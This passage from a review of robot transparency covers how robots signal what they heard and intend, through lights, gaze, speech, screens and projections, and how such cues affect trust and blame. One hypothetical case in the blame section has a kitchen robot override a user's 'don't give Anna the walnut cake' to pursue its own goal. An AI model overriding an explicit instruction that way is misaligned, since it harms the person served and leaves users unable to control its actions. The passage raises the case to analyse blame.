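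If a visitor picked the wrong token, the robot made a sad face and said something like "Mmmh" or "Are you sure?" within half a second. After repeated wrong picks, its face became confused and then angry. Nobody had told the visitors that the robot would do this, so they had to work out that it was a hint.

Visitors who took longer to put a token down were more likely to put a wrong one back, which Andriella and colleagues take as a sign that they had understood the robot's reaction. People who moved quickly may have placed the token before taking in the reaction. Visitors who put more wrong tokens back also made fewer mistakes, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because the researchers counted each wrong token as either a success for the signal, if it went back to its place, or a mistake, if it stayed on the board. The study also had no comparison group whose robot did not react,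 so some people may have put tokens back for other reasons.

The design is useful because of its timing. A "Mmmh" that comes as a hand lifts the letter O clearly refers to that letter. Similarly, a puzzled look straight after the word "green" would show the speaker which word to repeat, while the same look two seconds later would make the speaker doubt the whole sentence had been understood. A robot that waits for a silence before it processes speech, as Pepper did in the museum, can only react to the whole sentence.

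The robot in Barcelona also had the right answer in advance, because the puzzle had only one solution, but a robot that takes instructions has no such answer to check against.

### How a reach reveals its goal

People who watch a robot arm start to move can infer its goal from its path. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) presents a mathematical model of this inference that a robot can use to plan its movements. *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) gives the full derivation.

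The model starts from the assumption that people expect efficient movement. Let C be the cost of a path, such as its length. A wasteful path is possible but exponentially less likely, so its probability is proportional to exp(−C). By Bayes' rule, the probability that an observer gives to a goal G after seeing part of a path is:

P(G | path so far) ∝ P(path so far | G) × P(G)

The last term is how likely the observer thought the goal was beforehand. The term before it is the share of all routes to G that begin with the movement seen so far, weighted by their probabilities. Adding up every possible route is impractical, so Dragan and Srinivasa approximate the sum by using the cheapest route. If the hand started at S and is now at Q, this gives:

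P(G | path from S to Q) ∝ exp(−C(S to Q) − V(Q, G)) / exp(−V(S, G)) × P(G)

V(Q, G) is the lowest cost of any route from Q to G. The cost of the path so far is the same for every goal, so it cancels out. If cost is path length, the remainder is how much closer the hand has come to each object.

A path is legible if the true goal, G*, becomes probable early. The legibility score averages the probability of the true goal over the whole movement and gives the early part more weight:

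Legibility = ∫ P(G* | path up to t) f(t) dt ÷ ∫ f(t) dt, with for example f(t) = T − t

Here T is the duration of the movement. Predictability has a simpler score, exp(−C), which is highest for the path with the lowest C. The two scores can favour different paths, because the lowest-C path to one cup may also bring the hand closer to the other, and an observer then learns little from it.

Suppose the two cups stand 40 centimetres in front of the robot's hand, the white one 10 centimetres to the right of centre and the green one 10 centimetres to the left. Suppose also that every extra 5 centimetres of path makes a route less likely by a factor of e, about 2.7. The robot is reaching for the white cup, and an onlooker who heard nothing considers both cups equally likely targets. The hand can go straight to the white cup, or it can swing out to 14 centimetres right of centre and then come back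 in.

| Distance forward | Probability of the white cup, straight reach | Probability of the white cup, curved reach |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | 58% | 75% |
| 20 cm | 71% | 90% |
| 30 cm | 88% | 95% |

If we weight these three moments 3, 2 and 1, the straight reach has a legibility of about 0.67 and the curved one 0.83. But the curved reach is less predictable. Its path is about 4 centimetres longer, so someone who already knew the goal would consider the straight path 2.3 times as likely.

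The onlooker started with even odds, but the speaker has just asked for the green cup and expects the robot to fetch it. If the speaker starts out 90% sure of the green cup, the same formula gives the white cup a probability of only 21% when a straight reach is halfway there, and 44% at 30 centimetres. With the curved reach, the figures are 49% and 70%. The speaker is therefore slower than the onlooker to notice the misunderstanding, despite knowing best what they asked for, and exaggerating the movement gives them more time to object.

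When a robot reaches for the middle of three cups in a row, curving its path to either side suggests that it is reaching for one of the outer cups. The most legible path in this case is therefore also the most predictable one.

In their first experiment, Dragan and Srinivasa recruited 432 people online. Some watched a video of a dot, a two-armed robot called HERB or a person moving towards one of two objects, and stopped it when they thought they knew which one the mover was heading for. Wrong guesses scored zero, and correct guesses scored higher the earlier they came. Scores averaged 6.75 for the legible paths and 5.73 for the predictable ones, compared with 2.5 for guessing at random. The difference was reliable but small, explaining about 2% of the variation in scores.

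Other people compared each path with the one they had imagined beforehand. The straight path matched expectations better for the dot and the person, but not for HERB. Dragan and Srinivasa asked five more people why, and each expected a different movement. One thought HERB's hand was so big that it would have to go round the other object, and another expected it to move one joint at a time. A formula that assumes people expect the shortest path will wrongly predict what such observers infer.

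Exaggeration also helps only up to a point. In a second experiment, 297 people watched the dot follow paths with seven degrees of exaggeration. Their scores improved as the exaggeration increased to a moderate level, then stopped improving. In a follow-up, 90 people saw only the first half of a path. With the most exaggerated version, they were less confident and less often right than with the moderate one, and more inclined to think the dot was heading for neither object. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore limit how much the planner can exaggerate a path, so that it stays within the range where the model describes people well.

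These experiments used videos with two marked objects, and participants only had to choose between them. In *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, Dragan (2015) also tested the movements in a task that people did with a robot. The results suggest that legible and predictable movement improved performance and made the collaboration more fluent, and that people felt more trust and comfort.

### Showing what the robot can't do

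Legible reaching movements are designed on the assumption that the hand will reach its target. If the white cup is stuck to the counter, the arm stops there, and someone watching may not know whether the robot is trying to lift the cup, push it or merely touch it. In *Expressing Robot Incapability*, Kwon, Huang and Dragan (2018) designed movements that show both what the robot is trying to do and why it can't.

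Their method keeps the hand where it got stuck and has the rest of the robot imitate the movement the hand would have made. For a heavy cup, the elbow rises while the gripper stays put. For a shelf that won't budge, the elbow, shoulder and base all move forward. The software looks for a smooth movement in which these parts score highly on:

|v| × |w| × (cos θ)^k

Here v is how a body part moves, w is how the hand should have moved, and θ is the angle between them. A larger k gives direction more weight relative to size. If the hand should have gone straight up and k is 1, an elbow that rises 10 centimetres scores almost the same as one that moves 14 centimetres at 45 degrees. If k is 3, the vertical movement scores twice as much. Direction matters because a big movement in the wrong direction is easy to notice but hard to interpret.

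In two preliminary studies with 60 people each, participants found the goal easiest to recognise when the attempt was fast and the return slower, and when the robot repeated the attempt three times. The main experiment showed 120 people videos of a simulated robot failing at one of five tasks. Half saw the new movements. The rest saw the existing method, in which the robot backed off and repeated the part of the action it could complete.

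When people ranked four possible goals, 95% of those who saw the new movements put the right one first, compared with 60% of the others. The biggest gains were for pushing. Reaching for a cup already suggests lifting it, but a hand resting against a shelf could mean several things. People also ranked five possible causes of the failure, and the average position of the right one improved from 3.0 to 2.0. Second place is a fairly good result, because one of the wrong causes, that the robot was not strong enough, fits the movement just as well as the right one, that the object was too heavy.

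At the end, participants saw both robots and rated the one with the new movements as more trustworthy and a better teammate, although it had failed just as completely as the other.

The method applies only when the robot's hand is in place but can't continue the movement. Kwon and colleagues note that it can't express a failed grasp or a problem with perception, and a misheard word would be even harder to show through movement. The movement could even lead people to help the robot carry out its mistake. Someone who had not heard the request might see the robot straining at the white cup and pry it loose.

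### What lights can indicate

Lights are cheap, silent and visible from across a room. A designer can vary their colour, brightness and movement, for instance by flashing them or filling a ring step by step. People can recognise a reach for a cup by sight, but they have to know the code to interpret a light, because a colour such as magenta doesn't resemble any particular state.

Robot makers don't share a common code for what lights mean. Engineered Arts publishes a list of head colours for its humanoids, and rUNSWift's *LEDs* documents the lights on a university team's football robots.

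| Colour | Humanoid's head | Football robot |
|---|---|---|
| Red | Stopped | Main program not responding |
| Green | Starting up | Main program responding |
| Yellow | Silent mode | Main program not responding |
| Pink | Interacting with people | Error in the Python code |

On the football robot, the chest button shows the first three of these and a light on the left foot shows the last. Flashing changes what the chest button means, since solid red indicates sitting mode and flashing red indicates limp mode. Even the team's members can't fully rely on this code, because the page warns that they have not updated it for the latest model. Someone who had learned that a pink light means a humanoid is ready to talk would misread the football robot.

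Untrained people might understand a coloured signal from a robot better if it comes with other cues. *Evaluation of a Humanoid Robot's Emotional Gestures for Transparent Interaction* (2021) describes an online study in which 28 people rated the intentions and emotions they perceived in a humanoid's colours, icons, movements and gestures. The researchers wanted the robot to use these to express its internal state while learning. But people may misread the emotion, or read it correctly and still not know what it refers to. For example, a robot might display sadness because it didn't hear the speaker, dropped a cup or is low on battery.

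The experiments on R5 checked people's interpretations by asking observers why the robot's lights flashed. The published score combines that answer with others, so it doesn't show how many people understood the lights. However, the low scores without the plan display suggest that the lights alone did not make the robot's behaviour clear. A stricter test could use the method of Kwon and colleagues and have people choose between four possible meanings for each light before anyone explains the code. People who guessed would be right about a quarter of the time.

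NEO, 1X's humanoid robot for the home, has rings of light at its ears. According to 1X's product page, *NEO*, they communicate its "state and status (battery, attention, etc.)". Jang, Sleeper and Børnich (2025) announced in *NEO Home Robot* that the robot would sell for $20,000, with deliveries beginning in 2026. Owners can talk to it, and can schedule a remote expert to guide it through chores it doesn't know. Gadget Review's *This $20,000 Robot Lets Remote Operators Watch You Through Its Eyes* reports that, according to the company, the rings also light up when a remote operator is in control.

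None of these states shows what the instruction was. If the ring shows attention, the owner can tell that NEO is listening, but not that it heard "clean". The remote-control light shows that an operator is guiding the robot. That person may have interpreted the request, so a neatly folded pile of laundry is poor evidence of what the robot can understand unaided. The light also matters to guests, because someone elsewhere can see them through the robot's cameras. Engineered Arts reserves cyan for remote control. On any robot, a visitor who doesn't know the code could think such a light means that the robot is listening or needs charging.

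### When human-like signals suggest too much

People can interpret a robot's nod or glance without learning a code because they already know what these mean in other people. The main objection to these signals is that this knowledge can mislead them. A person who nods at a request has normally heard it, understood it and agreed to it, but a robot may nod only because its microphone picked up a voice. Breazeal and colleagues recognised this danger and argued that a robot's signals should correspond to its internal states in the way that people expect from one another.

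In *Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior*, Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when an expressive robot performs badly. Fifty men each spent about two and a half hours with a Pepper robot that a hidden operator controlled from a script. Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes* describes the procedure. For half of the men, Pepper made eye contact, gestured, nodded and said things like "uh-huh" while it listened. For the others, it spoke the same lines without moving.

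Each man chatted with Pepper and then made two kinds of decision with it, choosing an item for survival on a desert island and ranking five paintings. Pepper argued for different choices, and the researchers counted how often each man changed his mind. The first two rounds went smoothly. In the third, Pepper interrupted, made irrelevant remarks, gave illogical reasons and asked the men to repeat themselves.

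Trust fell sharply with both versions, and Pepper's influence on decisions fell by more than half. The men's brains and hormones, however, responded differently to the two versions. A sensor on the forehead recorded more activity in two brain regions when the animated robot made errors. One region helps people detect broken expectations, and the other helps them work out what someone else intends. The two regions also became more closely coordinated. In exploratory analyses, closer coordination predicted more oxytocin, a hormone best known for its role in bonding. More oxytocin predicted less trust, and less trust predicted less influence. This chain of associations did not appear with the motionless robot.

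Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues (2026), in *Why a friendlier robot loses your trust faster when It messes up*, interpret this as a change in how people classify an error. People see a motionless robot's mistake as mechanical, but they respond to the same mistake by an animated robot as they would to a person's bad manners.

That supports part of the objection, since human-like signals seem to lead people to apply social standards that the robot then fails to meet. However, the questionnaires covered trust and rapport, so the experiment doesn't show that the nods led anyone to overestimate how well Pepper could hear or understand. The main claim about faster loss of trust should also be treated with caution, because the men's stated trust dropped sharply with both robots. All of the men were young, they met only one kind of robot, and in the main procedure the errors always came last. Further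 analyses with a different order gave results in the same direction, but only weak support.

Pepper's nods came from the operator's script and were not connected to any speech processing. They were the kind of signal that Breazeal and colleagues warned against. Leonardo, by contrast, looked at a button because its software had detected someone pointing there, and people used that look to find errors. Removing signals like Leonardo's to keep expectations low would also make errors harder to find, and people lost trust in the motionless Pepper anyway.

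The kitchen robot should therefore keep its signals but move its head only in response to events in its software. It could turn to the speaker when it detects a voice, look at a cup when it has matched the request to that cup, and nod only when it is about to act. The robot would still nod after the misheard "clean", because its software has detected no error. So it should look at the white cup first, and keep looking at it long enough for the speaker to object.

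## What are speech, screens and projected images good for?

When the robot glances at the white cup, the speaker can't tell from this whether it heard "clean". The robot has to convey that in words, either aloud or on a screen. Designers can also use a projector or a headset to mark the cup or draw the route the robot will take to Anna. A headset here means glasses or goggles that overlay images on the wearer's view of the real room.

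| Channel | What it expresses well | How long it lasts | Who can perceive it | What it interrupts | What bystanders learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | Names, warnings, short reasons | Until the sentence ends | Anyone in earshot who knows the language | Conversation and concentration | Everything the robot says |
| Screen on the robot | Exact words, numbers, lists | As long as the designer likes | Anyone in front of it who can read it | Watching the robot or the task | Whatever they can read |
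| Projection | Objects, places, paths | While the projector is on | Anyone who can see the lit surface | Little, if people are already looking there | Which object or path, but seldom the words |
| Headset | Objects, places and paths in three dimensions | While the image is in view | Only the wearer | Part of the wearer's view | Nothing |

### Speech

People can listen while looking at something else, so speech suits information they need at once. Rudaz and Licoppe describe a 2018 study by Fischer and colleagues in which a medical robot announced what it was doing and what it would do next, for example "I am going to come closer now". The announcements made people more comfortable and increased their trust in the robot. Patients have good reason to want such a warning, and they may be facing away from the robot as it approaches.

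Lindahl (2026) reports that an assistive robot at Carnegie Mellon University began with similar announcements, which helped users anticipate physical contact. The team later let users adjust the robot's movements by speaking, and the robot confirmed the change or asked a question. *On the importance of patient acceptance for medical robotic imaging*, a study of robotic ultrasound scans of the neck, found that speech affected trust more than gestures did.

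In a later paper on the same medical robot, Fischer argued that revealing a robot's real capabilities and processing could hinder interaction. Conversations between people run smoothly largely because people leave so much unsaid. Fischer also warned that transparency can spoil the impression that a robot is like a person, and that people who learn about one advanced ability may assume the robot has others.

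This is compatible with the earlier finding, because "I am going to come closer now" describes an action and not the processing behind it. Adding that the robot's camera had located the patient's shoulder with 93% confidence would make the announcement longer without preparing the patient any better. But people can leave things implicit with each other because they can usually guess what the other person heard and knows, and they are worse at guessing this about robots. Few people would expect a robot to accept "This is a cup" and reject "It is a cup", as Johnny did in the teaching videos. Fischer's argument is therefore strongest for information that people would have guessed correctly.

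*Human-Robot Teaming Field Deployments* (Tanjim, Ekpo and colleagues, 2025) compares speech with lights in a noisy setting. Hospitals keep emergency supplies in a trolley called a crash cart, and staff can lose time searching its drawers. The researchers fitted one cart with a speaker and drawer lights. Teams of nine or ten health workers had 15 minutes to treat a mannequin of a critically ill one-year-old, while actors playing his relatives cried and shouted. Some teams had a cart that asked what they were looking for and named the right drawer, some had a cart that blinked a light on the drawer, and some had an ordinary cart. An operator looked up each item and triggered the speech or light.

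People who used the talking cart reported less effort than people who used the blinking one (p = 0.021) or the ordinary one (p = 0.019). They also reported less mental demand than people who used the blinking cart. However, only 45 of the 115 participants filled in the workload questionnaire, including 11 who had used the blinking cart. A test of all the workload ratings together was not significant (p = 0.086). Members of the same team may have given similar answers because they shared a session. The researchers did not measure how quickly teams found things.

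Speech would plausibly help, because a nurse can hear "Drawer 1" while looking at the patient but has to face the cart to see a light. One operator suggested moving the lights closer to the drawer handles. The other wanted a volume control and a spoken message for items not in the cart, since people had asked for several such items and got no explanation. Drawer lights are poorly suited to this message because the drawers stay dark both when an item is missing and when the robot hasn't heard the request.

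Speech can also distract people, as it did when the robot arm in the study by Belsare and colleagues read out a list of possible goals. It is less distracting during natural pauses. In *A transparency-based action model implemented in a robotic physical trainer* (Aharony, Krakovski and Edan, 2023), an exercise robot called Gymmy spoke between exercises, telling people how they had done and whether it would change the number of repetitions as a result. The 21 residents of a retirement community who tried it found this version more useful and easier to use than one that gave only basic instructions.

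But the basic version chose the number of repetitions at random, while the other adapted it to the person, so the residents may have liked the adaptation more than the explanations. In an earlier pilot, 51 students tried three versions that gave increasing amounts of information and couldn't reliably tell them apart, which suggests that people may not notice an explanation even when it is spoken aloud.

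### Screens

A screen suits information that people need to study or go back to. *A User Interface for Sense-making of the Reasoning Process* (Wang, Deigmoeller and colleagues, 2023) describes a web page for inspecting a simulated household robot. Users type a question or command, and the page can show the functions the software calls, the facts it uses and the objects it is considering. Five robotics experts used the page in their daily work for three weeks.

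One expert asked where there was something to eat, and the robot's answer included a fork. The expert opened the details of the robot's reasoning, found a link between "fork" and "eat" in its store of common-sense knowledge, and deleted that link. Another expert asked the robot to take a key to the kitchen, then asked where the key was, and the robot gave two places. The expert worked out from the map that the software had created a second copy of the key when the key moved.

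Either error would be hard to find by listening to a robot recite its reasoning, because the experts had to move back and forth between the answer and the facts behind it. But they were developers looking for faults, and even they found the diagram chaotic when it contained too much. Some also wanted the page to show how the software turned their sentences into function calls, because the software sometimes got this wrong. The feedback came from interviews and voluntary reports, so it shows how the experts used the page but not how much the page helped.

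People in conversation need far less on the screen, but they need it to stay there longer than it did on Pepper's. The woman who asked the robot to look up pointed at a transcript that had already disappeared. A screen could show the last instruction until the robot finishes acting on it, so that anyone who sees the robot pick up the white cup can check why.

### Images placed on the scene

Augmented reality adds computer images to people's view of the real world. Walker, Phung and colleagues (2022), in *Virtual, Augmented, and Mixed Reality for Human-Robot Interaction*, reviewed 175 papers on such images and on fully virtual environments for working with robots. They sorted the images into 39 kinds, which they call virtual design elements, in four categories:

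- **Virtual entities** are added objects, such as a simulated robot or a control panel.
- **Virtual alterations** change how a robot looks, for instance by giving a drone a pair of eyes.
- **Robot status visualisations** show the condition of the machine, such as its battery level or a faulty joint.
- **Robot comprehension visualisations** show what the robot believes about its surroundings, about particular objects or people, and about its task.

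The last category contains 20 of the 39 kinds. One of them, "entity locations", puts a ring, arrow or box around an object, including one the robot and the user are talking about. "Task status" shows how far a robot has got, or whether it has classed the task as successful. This is useful even when the robot is wrong, because people can compare the display with what they see. If the robot marks a delivery as complete while the cup is still on the counter, they know where to look for the fault. "Alteration previews" show a change before the robot makes it, such as where it will drill a hole. Walker and colleagues recommend them when a misinterpreted command would ruin the object.

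The taxonomy has no separate entry for the words a robot heard or the command it extracted from them. With most of these images, a person could detect a misheard word only from its effects, such as a ring around the wrong cup.

In *A Comparison of Visualisation Methods for Disambiguating Verbal Requests in Human-Robot Interaction*, Sibirtseva, Karaoguz and colleagues (2018) tested markings of this kind. Each of the 29 participants took turns with a two-armed robot, YuMi, to request Lego blocks from a table. When someone asked for "the red one", the system highlighted every red block, and the person could add a shape to narrow the choice. Once only one block matched, the robot picked it up. On its own turn, the robot highlighted the block it was requesting.

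Everyone used a monitor beside the table, a projector that lit the blocks themselves, and a headset, in varying order.

| Measure | Monitor | Projector | Headset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns with a mistake | 2% | 1% | 4% |
| Could observe the robot (1–7) | 6.07 | 6.48 | 5.62 |
| Display got in the way (1–7) | 3.45 | 1.86 | 4.03 |
| Engagement (1–7) | 4.25 | 4.25 | 4.89 |
| People who preferred it | 1 | 25 | 3 |

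Mistakes included asking for the wrong block and picking up a different block from the one the robot had requested. People made fewer with the projector than with the headset. The paper calls this difference significant but gives a p-value of 1.0, presumably a misprint. A round had 15 turns, so the averages amount to roughly one mistake every seven rounds with the projector and one every two with the headset. Sibirtseva and colleagues attribute the difference to the headset's narrow field of view, which made people lose sight of part of the table. They found no difference in how long requests took, but that test seems to have used only part of the data and could have missed one.

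The experiment had no version without highlighting, so it can't show how much the highlighting helped. It also tested ambiguous requests, not misheard ones. In a pilot, speech recognition software made many mistakes with the participants' descriptions, so the team had a person extract the colours and shapes instead.

To catch misheard words, the same design would need the robot to pause for a second or two after highlighting a single object, because a misheard request can seem unambiguous. If someone in the kitchen asked for "the cup", both cups would light up and the robot would wait. If it heard "the clean cup", only the white one would light up and, without the pause, the robot would reach for it straight away.

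Rosen, Whitney and colleagues (2017), in *Communicating Robot Arm Motion Intent Through Mixed Reality Head-mounted Displays*, found a larger effect on performance. They asked 32 people whether a robot arm would hit any of the blocks on a table. Everyone judged the same 14 movements in three ways:

- With no display, they watched the arm move and pressed a button to stop it if they expected a collision.
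- On a desktop monitor, they saw a model of the arm in its planned positions among blocks recorded by a depth camera. They could turn the view with a mouse.
- In a headset, they saw the planned positions over the real table and could walk around it.

Participants correctly judged whether movements would cause a collision 60% of the time without a display, 66% with the monitor and 76% with the headset. They took about seven seconds less to answer with the headset than with the monitor, a 62% reduction. A measure that allows for a tendency to call more movements collisions nearly doubled, from 0.94 to 1.79, so that tendency alone doesn't explain the improvement.

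The researchers alternated the order of the monitor and headset, so practice can't explain the difference between them. But everyone did the task without a display first, which may have lowered the scores for that condition. The monitor was not reliably better than no display (p = 0.065).

The headset may have done well here and badly with the Lego because it is hard to tell from a flat picture whether an arm will clear a stack of blocks, but easy to find blocks lying on a table. A projector draws on surfaces, so it couldn't easily show an arm's path through the air.

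Time can be a poor measure of whether such images help. In *Mixed Reality as Communication Medium for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2022), people assembled something with a Baxter robot, with or without headset images of the robot's intentions. With the images, they collided with it less and were more willing to help it by straightening a badly placed tool. They weren't reliably faster, because a collision added only a few seconds to a task lasting ten minutes or more.

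*Seeing Thru Walls* (2021) summarises a study by Hetherington in which projecting a robot's immediate and future path onto the floor worked better than flashing lights. It also describes an experiment by Andersen in which people made fewer errors with projected instructions than with a monitor or written text. But projected images work only if people are looking at them. *Towards A Robot Explanation System* (2019) points out that this makes projection unsuitable when the robot needs to start an explanation. Objects and people can also block the beam, and bright light can wash the image out. A robot could call out "Is this the one?" as it lights up a cup, using speech to attract attention and the light to show which cup it means.

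### Showing which commands a robot can accept

A transcript or a highlighted block shows how a robot interpreted an instruction, but people may also need to know beforehand what they can ask for. Walker and colleagues relate these needs to two problems people have with complex machines. Showing the available commands reduces the "gulf of execution", which is the difficulty of turning a goal into an input the machine accepts. Showing what the robot has just recognised reduces the "gulf of evaluation", which is the difficulty of working out what state the machine is in.

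The images that Walker and colleagues call "command options" show which actions a robot can currently take. The robot might highlight the objects it can pick up and where it can grip them. It might also show that it can't do something the user probably wants, and why, instead of ignoring the request.

The Lego experiment shows why such a display could help. The researchers had told participants that YuMi understood only colours and shapes, but in the first round people still tried phrases such as "the one closer to you". Requests took an average of 21 seconds in that round and 14 seconds in the third. A reminder beside the blocks might have saved some of that time. The system did use highlighting to show what the robot had understood so far. When several identical blocks matched a request, it also displayed a number next to each one so that people knew what they could say next.

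Suppose the kitchen robot lights up every object it can carry. Both cups glow, so the speaker knows the robot can bring either. But if the robot mishears "green" as "clean", the glow doesn't change, and the speaker needs a different display to notice the error. A transcript would show that error, but not which tasks the robot can do. Someone who asks the robot to empty the dishwasher may see the sentence transcribed perfectly without learning that the robot can't open the door.

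A robot with a fixed grammar, such as Johnny, could display the phrases it accepts. A robot with a language model accepts too many phrasings to list, and a few examples might make people think it understands nothing else. Its physical abilities are limited, though, so it makes more sense to show the objects it can handle and what it can do with them. Fischer's warning about assumed abilities applies here too, because a label showing that the robot can carry a cup may lead people to believe it can carry a full one.

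### Where people look

The museum visitors who had a transcript spent more time looking at it than at the rest of the robot. But the participants in *Here's Looking at You, Robot* (2023) focused on the robot's gaze and speech, although one version also gave them additional information on a screen. They were debating with the robot whether it is right to push one person off a bridge to save several others (the footbridge dilemma). The paper concludes that transparency cues may be of little use in critical decisions if people don't observe them.

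This difference may come partly from the measurements. The museum's eye-tracking figures cover only the three seconds after each turn, while the debate finding is qualitative. Someone may glance at a screen repeatedly and still describe the encounter in terms of what the robot said. The museum conversations lasted nearly four and a half minutes on average, and visitors looked at the transcript area for 27 seconds during the periods analysed. For someone who took exactly 20 turns in a conversation of average length, those 27 seconds would be about a tenth of the total. They could have read nearly every transcript and still have looked elsewhere most of the time.

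Pepper's tablet was blank except when it showed the visitor's own words, and a sudden change in an empty space attracts attention. The words also helped visitors decide whether to repeat themselves. In the debate, people could follow the robot's argument by listening, so they may have had less need for the extra information on the screen.

The tasks also differed. Visitors to the museum were chatting with a robot that often misheard them, and many were probably testing what it could do. A moral argument gives people more reason to watch the speaker's face, as they would with a person. In *Are we seeing eye-to-eye?*, eye tracking showed that 31 people spent most of their interviews with a Furhat robot looking at its face. The museum visitors with a blank tablet also looked mainly at the robot's head and body. People may look at a robot's body by default and turn to a screen when it offers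 something they can use straight away.

Researchers could test these explanations by using the same robot and screen for a casual chat and a moral debate, and tracking where people look throughout. They should also ask people what the screen showed, because people can look at text without reading it. Until then, designers of robots for serious discussions shouldn't assume that people will read a side screen. A robot may mishear a key point, so it is safer for it to say aloud what it understood before it replies.

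### People who miss a cue and people who overhear it

Every channel excludes some people. Blind people can't use a screen, a projection or a robot's glance, and deaf people can't use a spoken announcement. Text doesn't help young children or visitors who don't know the language, and slow readers may not finish a sentence in three seconds. People with the most common form of colour blindness may confuse the green and red bubbles in the chat window that Hindemith and colleagues tested.

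The experiments provide little evidence about these groups. Sibirtseva and colleagues excluded people with colour vision deficiencies. They also excluded people who wore glasses, because the headset didn't fit over them. Most participants preferred the projector, but all of them could see its colours.

Presenting the same information both in speech and on a screen would help. The robot could say "I'll take Anna the clean cup" while displaying the sentence. A deaf person needs captions of the robot's speech as well as a transcript of what it heard, but the museum's Pepper displayed only the transcript. A blind person needs the robot to read the command back, even if others would find that tedious, so users should be able to choose.

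A cue that reaches more people also gives the person who gave the instruction less privacy. In the museum, a public transcript was often useful because bystanders could read it and explain what had gone wrong. But if a care home resident asked a robot to fetch incontinence pads, a transcript would reveal the request to anyone close enough to read it, and a spoken confirmation would reveal it to everyone in earshot. If the robot misheard, its screen could also attribute something embarrassing to a person who never said it.

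The private part of an instruction is often the part most worth checking. If the robot says only "I'll bring it now", it reveals nothing private, but the resident can't tell that it is about to fetch the wrong medicine. The robot could instead send the full command to the resident's phone and limit its public cues to "fetching" and "delivering". A headset would also be private, but few people would wear one all day to talk to a robot.

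### Matching channels to the robot's processing

The table lists channels that suit each layer of processing. "Yes" means an experiment found people performed or understood better with the cue than without it. "Partly" means the evidence concerns only attitudes or behaviour, or the study couldn't isolate the cue's effect.

| Layer | Suitable channel | Tested? |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | A light or icon when the robot detects a voice | Not on its own |
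| Speech transcript | Text on the robot's chest | Partly: visitors used it to find errors, but Rudaz and Licoppe did not score their accuracy |
| Extracted command | Reading the command back | Partly: Bonial and colleagues changed other things at the same time |
| Extracted command | Projected marks on the matching objects | Partly: Sibirtseva and colleagues had no version without marks |
| Inferred goal | A box around the object on a tablet, or a voice naming it | Yes: Belsare and colleagues |
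| Reasoning | A screen that people can explore | Partly: Wang and colleagues collected feedback from five experts |
| Reasoning | A short spoken reason during a pause | Partly: Aharony and colleagues also changed how the robot adapted |
| Execution state | Spoken announcements | Partly: Fischer and colleagues found more comfort and trust |
| Execution state | A live diagram of the plan on a monitor | Yes: Wortham and colleagues |
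| Movement | The planned path in a headset | Yes: Rosen and colleagues, though the version without a display always came first |
| Movement | The planned path projected on the floor | Partly: *Seeing Thru Walls* reports that projected arrows improved understanding and comfort, but gives no figures |

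## Do these displays change trust, blame and moral judgement?

Designers mostly build transparency cues to help people while a robot is working, but people also use them after something has gone wrong to decide whose fault it was. Suppose the kitchen robot hands Anna a slice of walnut cake and she has an allergic reaction. The movement everyone saw could have had at least three different causes.

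| Case | What the speaker said | Speech transcript | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mishearing | "Don't give Anna the walnut cake" | "Give Anna the walnut cake" | The recogniser dropped a word |
| Bad order | "Give Anna the walnut cake" | "Give Anna the walnut cake" | The speaker asked for something harmful and the robot did it |
| Overridden order | "Don't give Anna the walnut cake" | "Don't give Anna the walnut cake" | The software ranked another goal, such as serving everyone dessert, above the instruction |

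The instruction a robot recognised is relevant to blame because it bears on what information the robot had, whether anyone intended the result, and who gave the order.

### How people arrive at blame

*Moral reasoning in a digital age* (Mara, Leichtmann and colleagues, 2024) uses the Path Model of Blame, which the psychologist Bertram Malle and others published in 2014. According to this model, people first notice that someone has broken a norm, then work out who caused the violation. If the harm was unintentional, they ask whether each party should have prevented it (obligation) and whether each could have done so (capacity).

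In the mishearing case, the speaker tried to prevent the harm and could have done more only if the robot had shown what it was about to do. Its makers could have had it confirm any request about food for someone with an allergy. In the bad-order case, blame depends largely on whether the speaker knew about the allergy and whether the robot had a record of it. If the robot overrode a good order, the speaker did nothing wrong, and the people who set the robot's priorities are most to blame.

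Only the transcript of the overridden order includes the word "don't", which distinguishes it from the other two cases. The mishearing and the bad order produce identical transcripts. The speaker can usually tell those two apart from memory, but someone who comes in afterwards has to rely on the speaker's account. None of the three transcripts shows whether the speaker knew about the allergy.

### When people see no reason for what a robot did

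People who can't see why a robot did something may blame someone nearby. *Blaming yourself, your partner, or an unexpected event* (Hsiung, León and colleagues, 2023) describes field observations of a delivery robot in a hospital. When nurses couldn't explain what the robot did, they blamed co-workers for disturbing it.

Kim and Hinds (2006), in *Who Should I Blame?*, studied how a robot's autonomy and transparency affect how people assign blame. Scheutz, Thielstrom and Abrams (2022), in *Transparency through Explanations and Justifications in Human-Robot Task-Based Communications*, cite the results as a warning to companies that would prefer that their robots not disclose errors. On their reading, hiding the reasons for an error makes people more likely to wrongly blame other humans, without reducing the blame they put on the robot.

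If that is right, explanations mainly protect the people around the robot. Someone who finds Anna ill after the robot overrode a good order might suspect the speaker of carelessness, and a transcript containing "don't" would clear the speaker. But blaming other people less is an improvement only if they were innocent. If a nurse had blocked the delivery robot's path, an explanation that led colleagues to blame her less would have made their judgement worse.

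Hsiung and colleagues ran their own experiment with human pairs as a first step towards studying robots. They asked 55 participants to balance a weighted box with a partner and carry it along a fixed path. Some pairs encountered a surprising event on the way. Participants who had no surprise tended to blame themselves, while those who had one blamed themselves, their partner and the event to a similar degree. The researchers had expected people to blame their partners when the task went badly, especially after a surprise. Participants who had a surprise also trusted their partner more than the others did.

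People may be less generous to machines. Hsiung and colleagues cite a computer game in which a player and a software agent steered a ball together. Players blamed the agent when they lost and took the credit when they won.

### Explanations in a mushroom app

The largest experiments on whether explanations change blame used an app. Mara and colleagues tested 911 people online in two studies. In the first, 410 people decided which of 15 photographed mushrooms to pick, with advice from an AI app called Forestly. For about half of them, the app also highlighted the parts of each photograph that had most influenced its classification and showed example images. Everyone then imagined following the app's advice about a mushroom and giving the mushroom to a friend, who fell ill. They rated how much they blamed the AI and themselves.

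| Blame (1–7) | No explanations | Explanations |
|---|---|---|
| The AI | 4.15 | 3.72 |
| Oneself | 5.34 | 5.53 |

People who had seen explanations blamed the AI less (p = 0.012), but the effect was small (a quarter of a standard deviation). They did not reliably blame themselves more (p = 0.15).

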